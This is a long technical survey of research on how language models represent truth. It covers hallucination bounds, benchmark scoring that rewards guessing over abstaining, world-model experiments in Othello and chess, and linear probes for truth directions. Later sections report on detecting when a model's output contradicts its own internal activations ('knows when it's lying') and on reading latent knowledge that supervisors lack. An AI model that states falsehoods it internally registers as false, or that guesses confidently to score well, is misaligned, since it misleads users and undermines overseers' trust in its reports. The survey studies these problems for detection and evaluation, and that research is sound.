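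Merrill and colleagues suspected that people write more redundantly than the theory allows, so they looked for sentences in books, news, reviews and Wikipedia that followed logically from the five sentences before them. Depending on the source, 0.24% to 1.88% of sentences did. They estimated that writers who behaved as the theory assumes would produce fewer than one in 20,000. About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions, as when a reviewer complained that a beer came with a lemon in it and then stressed that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

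The way writers use conclusions might explain the reversal. A good explanation makes the next sentence easier to understand, which may lead writers to add a conclusion that the explanation already entails. Merrill and colleagues show that this could raise the score of entailed pairs, but they can't yet predict which kinds of sentence will show the reversal. They also don't rule out that the models simply misestimate the probabilities.

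So the probabilities of real models contain information about entailment, which a theory of pure word association would not obviously predict. But the researchers needed labeled examples to learn which way to read that information. Someone relying on the theorem alone would have read it backward for most of the broad collections.

### Why a good predictor produces falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model can be expected to generate falsehoods even if its training text contains none. Their proof concerns base models, which have had only pre-training. It applies to any system fitted to the distribution of text, whether or not the system is a transformer or predicts one token at a time.

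Birthdays are their main example. If people often write sentences like "her birthday is March 4", a model that imitates them has to produce such sentences about as often. Some will be about people whose birthdays appeared in the training data only once or never. The model can get the form of these sentences right and still have no basis for choosing the date.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues divide plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. They then consider an easier task than writing, which is to look at a text and classify it as valid or not. Half the test cases come from real text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this job if one counts a text as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The model's rate of generating errors then satisfies

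error rate ≥ 2 × (classification error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the model misclassifies 10% of the test cases and δ is close to zero, at least about 19% (0.20 − 2/364) of its answers will be false.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often real text and the model's own text fall above the probability threshold. Pre-training tends to close this gap, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training penalty by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that always said "I don't know" could escape the bound, but it would predict text very poorly.

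The bound is simpler for facts that follow no pattern, like birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many never appeared, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing.

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that some questions are unanswerable, so accuracy can never reach 100%, but a model can avoid falsehoods by abstaining.

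Post-training could teach a model to abstain but often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than the model would get for abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and only one gave any credit for admitting ignorance.

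Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

points for answering, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure loses one point on average by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 95% sure gains half a point.

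This penalty seems clearly better than rewarding every guess. It helps most when a model has low confidence in its wrong answers, as it would when guessing an obscure person's birthday. But a model may be very confident of a misconception that every source repeats, and the penalty can correct that error only on questions where the examiner knows the right answer.

### Is the architecture to blame?

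In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject this account. They argue that transformers represent only associations between tokens, so rewards can't teach them to recognize the limits of their knowledge. A transformer has to produce some continuation, and where its training text was sparse, it fills the gap with something that sounds right. They take a low probability to indicate a lack of precedent in the text, not doubt. They conclude that only an outside system can supply truth.

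Their evidence comes from *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025). The oracle turns a model's claim into a subject, a relation and an object, such as a river, "flows through" and a state. It then checks the claim against a database of facts and a set of rules, and blocks it if it fails. Ackermann and Emanuilov tested the oracle on questions about American rivers and about philosophers. A model they fine-tuned to abstain did so with a precision of only 56.7%, while the system with the oracle reached 100% and gave no false answers.

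The rebuttal is right that benchmarks are only part of the cause, but Kalai and colleagues say this too. In their account, falsehoods originate in the statistics of pre-training, and benchmark scoring explains only why later training fails to remove them. Their bound applies to any architecture, so replacing the transformer wouldn't avoid it.

A transformer has to output something, but it can output "I don't know." Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that this would be just another learned phrase. Even if it is, it helps a user if it appears when the model would otherwise be wrong. That depends on whether anything inside the model distinguishes those cases, which the network's design doesn't determine. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that activations carry signals about accuracy and uncertainty.

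The oracle experiment can't settle the question. One model that abstained badly after one kind of fine-tuning doesn't show that every model must. A filter that blocks everything missing from a good database will also stop false answers, whatever happens inside the model. The evaluation assumed that the system extracted every claim perfectly, which Ackermann and Emanuilov acknowledge would not hold in practice. The database, which served as the outside source of truth, drew on DBpedia, a collection of facts taken from Wikipedia, so it was also largely based on what people had written.

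### Invariance as a sign of truth

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, proposes that invariance, meaning that something stays the same when circumstances change, might be a better guide to truth than probability. An unlikely statement can be true, as when someone wins the lottery, and a lie becomes probable if it is repeated often enough in the training data. The training penalty can also barely differ between right and wrong answers. On a question with two options, the penalty is 0.67 for a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.51, and 0.71 for a model that gives it 0.49 and so picks the wrong answer.

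The idea comes from a later book by Nozick, *Invariances* (2001), which holds that an objective fact is one that is invariant under all "admissible transformations". In special relativity, for example, observers moving at different speeds disagree about an object's length but agree on a certain combination of distances in space and time, so the combination is the better candidate for an objective fact. Lopez-Paz applies the same reasoning to sources. If one enormous website says that Berlin is the capital of France and every encyclopedia, newspaper and teacher says Paris, a model trained mostly on the website will be more likely to output Berlin. A person who looked for claims that stay the same across sources would reject Berlin.

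He and three colleagues had turned this into a training method in 2019, called invariant risk minimization. The developer divides the data into environments, such as different hospitals or countries. The method then looks for a representation of the input, φ, for which a single predictor w is the best possible in every environment:

minimize over φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘φ), where w must also minimize Rᵉ for each e separately

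Here Rᵉ is the average error in environment e. Ordinary training would minimize the sum and drop the extra condition.

Lopez-Paz illustrates the difference with three quantities:

- X₁ is random, with variance e².
- Y equals X₁ plus noise with variance e².
- X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1.

The task is to predict Y from a weighted sum of X₁ and X₂, and the environment determines e. With both inputs, the best weights are 1/(e² + 1) for X₁ and e²/(e² + 1) for X₂. With X₁ alone, the best weight is always 1. The average squared errors follow from the same equations:

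| | e = 1 | e = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of X₁, used alone | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of X₂, used alone | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Weight of X₁, both used | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weight of X₂, both used | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average squared error, X₁ alone | 1 | 9 |
| Average squared error, both used | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The weight stays the same across environments only when X₁ is the sole input, and that weight matches how Y actually arises from X₁. Ordinary training would still use both inputs, because that gives a smaller error in each environment. But in a new environment with e = 0.5, the weights fitted at e = 3 give an error of 0.81, compared with 0.25 for X₁ alone.

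But the invariant predictor is much less accurate here. Its error at e = 3 is 9, while weights fitted at e = 1 give an error of 2.5 there. The invariant predictor ignores X₂, which is an effect of Y in the way that a thermometer reading is an effect of the temperature or a news report is an effect of what happened. Most of what a language model could learn about the world comes from reports of this kind, so it would lose most of that information if it discarded them all.

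There is also no complete list of admissible transformations. "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" is true in a London kitchen but false on a high mountain. One could conclude that the sentence is not objectively true, or keep it by adding "at sea-level pressure", but only someone who already knows that pressure matters would add that. Nozick thought that scientists discover the facts and the admissible transformations together, using each to correct the other. Lopez-Paz accepts this, and also that no general method exists for choosing environments.

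Lopez-Paz himself reports only limited evidence that invariant risk minimization does better than ordinary training in practice. The optimization is hard, developers have data from only a few environments, and a single label per example gives little information about how a predictor reached it.

Lopez-Paz hopes that language models will do better because they can write out their reasoning. In his proposed procedure, the model lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question, answers from each, and extracts what the answers have in common. Given a patient's symptoms, it might answer as a rheumatologist, a hematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers share nothing, it should abstain. Models sometimes change an answer when only the wording of the question changes, so there are errors for the procedure to catch. However, he offers it as a sketch and reports no test of it.

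It also couldn't catch a mistake that runs through all the training text, like the old count of 48 human chromosomes, because every specialist the model imitated would repeat it. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that such errors call for other models, retrieved documents or real-world experiments. Other models and documents help only if they don't share the mistake.

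## Training experiments in which the truth is known

Nobody can list all the falsehoods in a web-scale training set, so when a large model behaves oddly, it is hard to tell whether the text or the model is the cause. Training a small model from scratch avoids this problem. The experimenter invents a world, generates training data from it, decides how much of the data is false and in what way, and then examines the model's internal representations or which statements it assigns higher probability. If a truth direction appears, that data and that training were enough to produce one. Large models may acquire theirs differently, because ordinary text contains many other cues, such as style and topic.

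### Worlds made of board games

The best-known early experiment produced Othello-GPT, Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of a network that represents a situation in order to predict text. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained the network on lists of moves, without showing it a board or the rules, and it learned to continue games with legal moves. Probes could read the current position from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to match a different position, the predicted moves also changed, at least in some situations.

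These probes had to be non-linear, because linear ones did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the choice of labels caused the poor results. The original probes classified each square as black, white or empty, but Othello-GPT encodes it as mine, yours or empty, from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. With the new labels, a linear probe works well, and adding a vector to the activations is enough to control the predicted moves. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels, even though the activations contain the information.

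Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board even from a single-layer version of OthelloGPT. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and reported up to 99% accuracy on a test of whether the models had learned the board layout. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, which is that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to work out which moves are legal.

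Other tests suggest that such a model does not base everything it does on the board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, reasoned that a model with a usable representation of the board should rely on it when learning something new. They gave each Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned models on a few labeled games. If the models relied on the board, two games that reach the same position by different moves should get the same prediction, and games that reach different positions should often get different ones. But the predictions tended to depend on which moves were legal next, which was all the original training had required the models to predict.

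Vafa and colleagues found something similar with simulated planets. A transformer predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. But when they fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, its answers implied nonsensical laws of gravity that differed between slices of the data.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each. They call a model sound if its preferred move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. On ordinary test games, the models with the largest training sets chose legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. The models then played against an adversary that always chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to a single illegal reply. None of the 24 was sound. A model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move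 in just under 40% of the adversarial games that began with familiar openings, and in 86% of those that began with 60 random legal moves.

Probes could often still read the correct board, and in one set of contests a probe's reading was enough to rule out about 81% of this model's illegal moves. Training models to report the board as well as the next move made almost no difference to soundness. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the board does not cause the predictions. However, their probes read only the last layer, and earlier layers might use the board representation. The Othello interventions show that a network can use such a representation, but the chess results show that near-perfect prediction on ordinary games doesn't guarantee that it always will.

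### How a truth direction can arise

These training games contained only legal moves, but ordinary text contains both true and false statements. Researchers had already found truth directions in large language models. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that next-token prediction produces such directions because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognizes the first claim as false can better predict the second.

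The researchers' evidence from real text that false statements cluster together is weak. In 2,913 news articles, annotators had marked about 2% of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions in the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the annotators counted an event as false when the article presented it as not having happened, so "The minister did not resign" contains a false event, though the sentence may well be true. The training experiments don't depend on the news data, because the researchers build the clustering into them.

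Each training example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. If the attributes are capitals, one example might be "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Every subject has exactly one true attribute. Both attributes are true with probability ρ. Otherwise, the generator picks both at random. No token marks whether the attributes are true or random, but a model that has learned the capital of France can infer this from the first pair.

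Suppose half the examples are reliable and there are 512 possible attributes. A model that has memorized every capital but ignores reliability does best by giving the true second attribute a probability of about 0.5 and spreading the rest evenly. Its penalty on the second attribute is about 0.69 in a reliable example and 6.93 in an unreliable one. A model that checks the first pair can be almost certain of the second attribute in reliable examples, for a penalty near zero. In unreliable ones it can give every attribute a probability of 1/512, for a penalty of 6.24. It saves 0.69 in both cases. For any ρ, when there are many attributes, the average saving is

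H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

which is largest at ρ = 0.5 and only 0.056 at ρ = 0.99. Next-token prediction therefore rewards a model for working out whether one statement is true, provided that this helps it predict another.

The simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues analyze has one attention layer, which adds up contributions from the tokens so far. A normalization step then scales the result to a fixed length. During training, each subject comes to contribute its true attribute minus itself, and each attribute comes to contribute the subject it belongs to minus itself. If all these contributions are equally strong, they add up like this:

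- France, Paris: (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0
- France, Rome: (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome), where nothing cancels

A true pair therefore leaves a shorter vector than a false one. The paper proves that no linear probe can separate the two before normalization. Normalization divides the whole vector by its length, so everything else in it, such as the part that marks the token's position, ends up larger after a true pair, and a linear probe can detect that difference. The same scaling also enlarges the part that predicts the second attribute, which makes the model more confident after a true statement than after a false one.

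When the researchers trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on data in which 99% of examples were true, the model learned in two phases. It memorized the attributes within the first 1,000 batches, and gave the true attribute a probability near 1 even when the first statement had been false. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and the model's confidence after false statements fell at around the same time. Raising the proportion of true examples delayed the direction, which fits the fact that it improves prediction less when false examples are rarer. The direction still emerged at 99.9%, but not at 100%. Slightly larger transformers went through the same phases when trained on short English statements about, for example, where people work.

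In this invented world, the true attribute is the one that the data most often pairs with a subject. If the experimenters had given France a different capital, the data would have changed and the model would have learned the new one. This roughly meets Nozick's third condition, that a belief would be different if the facts were. But the model meets it only because the errors are random. If every example paired France with Rome, the same mechanism would mark that pair as true.

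Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in pretrained models. They had Llama 3 8B complete sentences about which language someone speaks. The model gave the correct completion less than a quarter as much probability after two false statements as after two true ones. Their hypothesis predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that a model continues any pattern in its prompt.

They also examined 15 versions of another model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different points in its training. Its recall of facts rose from 24% at step 3,000 to 82% at step 80,000 and then improved only slightly. The extra uncertainty caused by a false context kept growing for longer. The AUROC of a probe for whether the context was true, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.59 at step 3,000 to 0.83 at the end of training. These results resemble the two phases, although here the phases overlap.

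The mechanism seems to be different in Pythia, however. The researchers found no evidence that normalization creates the truth direction there. Instead, it emerges gradually over many layers. Their experiments with small models show that clustering true statements together is enough to produce a truth direction, but not that this is why large models have one.

### Random errors and consistent ones

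Errors in real text often follow patterns, because people copy misconceptions from one another and a faulty method produces consistent wrong answers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether this matters by training transformers on contradictory mathematics. The main dataset contains 5,000 problems, each with one correct worked solution and one wrong one. In the random condition, each wrong solution has its own random error. In the coherent condition, a single false rule produces all the wrong solutions to problems of a given type.

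A perfect predictor of this dataset would assign the correct solution a probability of exactly one half, so a model can favor the truth only by predicting the data imperfectly. The first version of the paper reported a strong preference for correct solutions over random errors and attributed it to compression. A model has to memorize random errors one at a time, but it needs about as little capacity to store a false rule as a true one.

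That version relied on comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution, which is misleading when an error can take many forms. If a model gives 50% to the correct solution and 5% to each of ten wrong ones, the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model is as likely to be wrong as right. The revised version instead adds up the probabilities of every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

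share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

| Parameters | Random errors: correct solution beats one wrong solution | Random errors: share of the correct solution | Coherent errors: share of the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 19% | 47% |
| 12 million | 84% | 32% | 48% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44% | 48% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59% | 49% |

(The last column covers only problems whose correct and wrong solutions are equally long, since shorter text tends to get more probability.)

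With random errors, the largest of these models favors correct solutions, but only modestly. The smaller models' low shares don't mean that they favor errors, because small models assign some probability to text that never occurred in training. On a related dataset with no false rule, the correct answer's share was 99.7% for the largest model but only 64% for the smallest. On a second dataset with random errors, models with 12 million or more parameters favored correct solutions.

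When the errors were coherent, models of all sizes showed no preference for the truth. Krestnikov found the same on Wikipedia paragraphs in which all the names were replaced consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". When coherent wrong solutions made up 80% of a mathematical dataset, models favored them over the correct ones in 90% of comparisons.

The compression explanation failed a test in which Krestnikov varied the number of constants that a false rule had to store, from one to 64. If models favored whatever compresses best, the correct answer's share should have risen as the false rule got longer. At 86 million parameters, it was 56% with one constant and 51% with 64. The revised paper withdraws the claim, although the title still contains it. The 56% is also an exception to the main result, since a rule with one constant is coherent and the model still favored the correct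 answer. The paper does not explain this exception.

Whether a model can predict the error does seem to matter. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the share for correct answers was between 54% and 57% when the errors were random. It fell to between 43% and 45% when a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer the dataset contained. Even then, the correct answer remained more likely than that wrong answer at the one model size for which the paper gives a figure in its main results. The lower share might mean that the models had moved toward the false answers, or just that they had become less sure of the correct one.

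These datasets don't indicate in advance whether a solution will be correct, so the models, unlike the four-token models, couldn't use a source's earlier statements to estimate its reliability. Krestnikov also measured only output probabilities. A model might represent correct and incorrect solutions differently internally and still give them equal probability, because equal probabilities best predict the data.

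### Working out what follows

A model can memorize capitals without any reasoning. To study reasoning, Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, trained models to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. A small problem of this kind might be:

- Facts: a, b
- Rules: if a and b, then c; if c, then d
- Question: is d provable?

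The first rule gives c and the second gives d, so the proof has a depth of two. Rules of this form, called Horn clauses, are an easy special case of the formulas that satisfiability solvers handle. The letters don't stand for anything, so a correct answer shows only that the model can follow entailment.

Randomly generated problems contain patterns that hint at the answer. In one set, statements that appeared more often were more likely to be provable, with a correlation of 0.43, so a model could do fairly well without deducing anything. Vompa and Tammet added nearly identical problems with opposite answers, which reduced the correlation to 0.08. They also trained the models to write out proofs, but prevented the direct answer from drawing on the written proof, so that they could compare answers given in a single pass through the network with answers given after written steps.

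The training problems had proofs up to six steps deep. The table shows accuracy on problems from a different generator, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Layers | Immediate answer, depth up to 6 | Immediate answer, depth 7 to 12 | Written steps, depth 7 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7% | 62.7% | 87.1% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 60.3% | 83.5% |
| 32 | 99.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 81.8% | 98.3% |
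| 128 | 100.0% | 93.2% | 98.3% |

With enough layers, the models no longer needed written steps for proofs as deep as those in training. They did less well on deeper proofs, especially in larger problems. When problems had up to 60 different statements instead of 30, even the 128-layer model solved only 78% of the deeper ones without written steps, and 83% with them.

The number of layers matters because deduction happens in sequence. If each layer applies every rule whose conditions are already met, a proof of depth six needs six layers. Chains of simple rules can take fewer, because one layer can combine "if a then b" with "if b then c" to get "if a then c", and the next layer can combine the results. The number of steps covered doubles with each layer, so a proof of depth four needs only two layers.

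The researchers looked for traces of both methods with a probe that needs no training. It rotates the activations of an earlier layer to line up with those of the last layer, then applies the model's own output step. In an eight-layer model, when every rule had one condition, the probe could read the answer about as early as the shortcut would allow. When every rule had three conditions, it could read the answer only after a number of layers roughly equal to the depth of the proof. In models with more layers, the probe was better at reading whether other statements in the problem, such as c in the example, were provable.

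These readings suggest that the models keep track of what they have proved, but Vompa and Tammet did not show that the answer depends on the states they read. Neither method explains why near-perfect accuracy at depth six required many more than six layers.

The good results also depended on training with written proofs. Models trained only to give the answer did not improve with more layers, scoring 66% with eight layers, 54% with 16 and 62% with 32 on proofs of depth up to six. Ordinary training doesn't seem to teach this skill either. When open language models with about 30 billion parameters had to answer similar problems immediately, their accuracy fell to chance at depth two or more with the generator used in the table, and below 70% beyond depth two with the generator used in training. When they could write out their steps, the best of them, Qwen3, was right more than 90% of the time.

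## Whether truth can be read from a trained model's activations

Ravfogel and colleagues could choose how often the statements in their invented world were true. Researchers who study an already trained language model can't control this. Instead, they give the model statements known to be true or false, record its activations, and look for a direction that separates the two.

### Training and testing a probe

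Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow a typical procedure. Their simplest dataset has 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true. They run each statement through a model and record the activations at the final period, because attention can bring information there from every earlier word. At each layer they subtract the average activations, μ, and fit the formula

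p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ))

Here h and w are again the activations and the weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the weighted sum into a probability. Training on 70% of the statements adjusts w so that p is high for true statements and low for false ones. The fitted w is the truth direction at that layer.

The researchers test the probe on the other 30%. Their main model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has 4,096 activations per position, and the probe learns from only 1,116 statements. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels, even random ones, so its score on the training statements means little. The test score is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher p than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means that the probe ranks every false statement above every true one, so reversing its ranking would give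 a perfect score.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use an even simpler probe, the average activations of the true statements minus the average activations of the false ones:

w = μ_true − μ_false

Ordinary fitting looks for the boundary that best separates the training examples, so it can tilt the direction w away from another feature that overlaps with truth. Using the difference between the average activations for true and false statements avoids this tilt if the other feature is equally common in both groups. In tests, this method transferred slightly better to new kinds of statement.

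A high score can also come from the probe or the wording instead of the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues checked the probe by replacing the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and training four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes' AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four when the model had its real weights.

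In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) tested whether wording alone predicts which of Marks and Tegmark's statements are true, by training classifiers on the statements' letters and words without a language model. On plain statements about cities, the classifiers' accuracy was 46%, about chance, so a probe that does well on them must be using information the model adds to the wording. But on statements of the form "x is larger than y", the classifiers reached 99%, presumably because they can learn which numbers tend to follow "than" in the true statements. A probe's near-perfect accuracy on those statements is therefore no evidence that the model represents truth.

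A probe that passes both checks shows that the activations contain information about truth, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether the model does, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its answers change.

### Looking for truth without labels

People can only label statements whose truth they know, or think they know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted a method that would still work when a model knows something its supervisors don't. Their contrast-consistent search uses logic in place of labels:

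1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Record the activations for both texts.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise a probe could simply detect the last word.
4. Fit a probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

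The fitting minimizes the average over all questions of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes uncertainty. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

The loss stays the same if the probe swaps true and false, so someone has to decide which output means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever choice gave the higher accuracy. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for favoring one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

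"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" describes a test that put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search, which reads answers from the model's activations, went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations still encoded correct answers when the model's output was wrong. However, a footnote reports that correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop.

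The main objection is that many features other than truth flip when the answer does. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any way of dividing questions into two groups gives a probe with the lowest possible loss. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for all the others. Both terms of the loss would be zero for every question, even though the probe's outputs would not depend on which answer is true.

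The proof shows only that such a probe exists. It might not be linear, or training might never find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using positive and negative film reviews. They added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Contrast-consistent search then did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting points, separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

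Another experiment used opinions, which appear in real text more often than a final "Banana". Each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice, and the probes learned her opinion instead of the review's. The prompt also said that everyone always copied Alice's answers, so representing her opinion prominently would help a model predict text. A subtler version described her general attitude to companies without giving her answer to any question, and almost half the probes still followed that attitude on questions about companies.

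This method's accuracy seems to depend little on logical consistency. Burns and colleagues also tried subtracting each "No" text's activations from those of its "Yes" text and finding the direction in which the differences varied most. This alternative uses no consistency loss and was right 70.1% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent. That feature is sometimes truth, but an engineer without labels would have no way to tell whether it was.

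### The trouble with "not"

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe, a small neural network, to classify sentences as true or false from a language model's activations. They used 6,084 labeled sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and always tested the probe on a topic missing from its training data. Its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the language model. Showing OPT-6.7b a few labeled examples and asking it directly whether a sentence was true gave only 54%.

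"The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying" also explains why a model might write something that its activations indicate is false. A model commits to one word at a time. After "Pluto is the", the word "smallest" is plausible because Pluto used to be the smallest planet. But few true sentences begin "Pluto is the smallest", and GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. A sentence's overall probability is a poor guide to its truth because that probability also depends on the sentence's length and how common its words are.

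After Levinstein and Herrmann found that these probes failed on sentences containing "not", Marks and Tegmark looked more closely at the geometry of the activations, using simpler and less ambiguous statements. When they plotted LLaMA-13B's activations along the two directions of greatest variation, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. But the direction that separated true from false in plain statements about cities was roughly at right angles to the one for negated statements. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, the directions were nearly opposite.

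They suggested that the model represents truth along with another feature that matches truth in one dataset and is reversed in another. Training on statements together with their opposites should cancel the other feature, and it did improve transfer. Garg's comparison supports this. In Llama 2, probes trained on both plain and negated statements about cities were 96% accurate on negated Spanish translations in the 13-billion-parameter model and 99% accurate in the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 50% for wording alone. Probes trained only on the plain statements were 75% and 37% accurate, respectively, on negated statements about cities.

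Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the probes were just detecting likely text. They trained a probe to tell likely from unlikely endings of nonfactual text and applied it to their factual statements. It was generally poor at separating true statements from false ones, especially among negated statements, where the true ones tended to be less likely. So the activations contain information about truth beyond how plausible the text is.

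In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler gave the second feature a precise role. They describe a statement's activations with two directions:

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·s·t_P

Here τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction t_G tracks truth in both plain and negated statements, whereas t_P reverses in negated ones and so tracks the product τ·s. This product is +1 for "Paris is in France" and also for "Paris is not in France", which is both false and negated. For these sentences, t_P indicates whether the city is in the country.

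A little algebra shows how a probe can fail. The difference between averages for plain statements points along t_G + t_P. For negated statements, true and false differ along t_G − t_P. How well a probe trained on plain statements works on negated ones depends on the product of these two directions:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still ranks true negated statements above false ones. If the two have the same length, the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements are at right angles, as Marks and Tegmark found, and the probe does no better than chance on negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe classifies true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

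Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions and classified simple statements with 94% accuracy and more realistic lies with 95%. They found the same two-dimensional structure in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B, and called it universal.

*Social Priors* (2026) applies t_G to a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers fitted the direction once and left it unchanged, then fine-tuned copies of the model so that each accepted one of four descriptions of the world as true and rejected the other three as false. In all 12 cases they could test, negating the claims lowered the reading for the description a copy accepted and raised it for those it rejected. A truth direction should behave this way, but the result also means that the direction follows what a model has learned to accept, which need not be true.

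### The same probe at different depths

Most of this work looked at a single layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Llama family and two from Gemma. All four were instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers had trained them further to follow requests. They also made the statements progressively harder to check:

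| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| F0: one fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| F1: negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| F2: two facts joined by "and" | A sentence stating both that Paris is in France and that Dortmund is in Germany. |
| F3: counting among two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. |
| F4: counting among five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. |
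| F5: two counts among six cities | A sentence stating that, of six listed cities, exactly 2 are in Germany and 1 is in Greece. |
| A1: one operation | 37 + 15 = 52. |
| A2: two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48. |
| A3: three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. |

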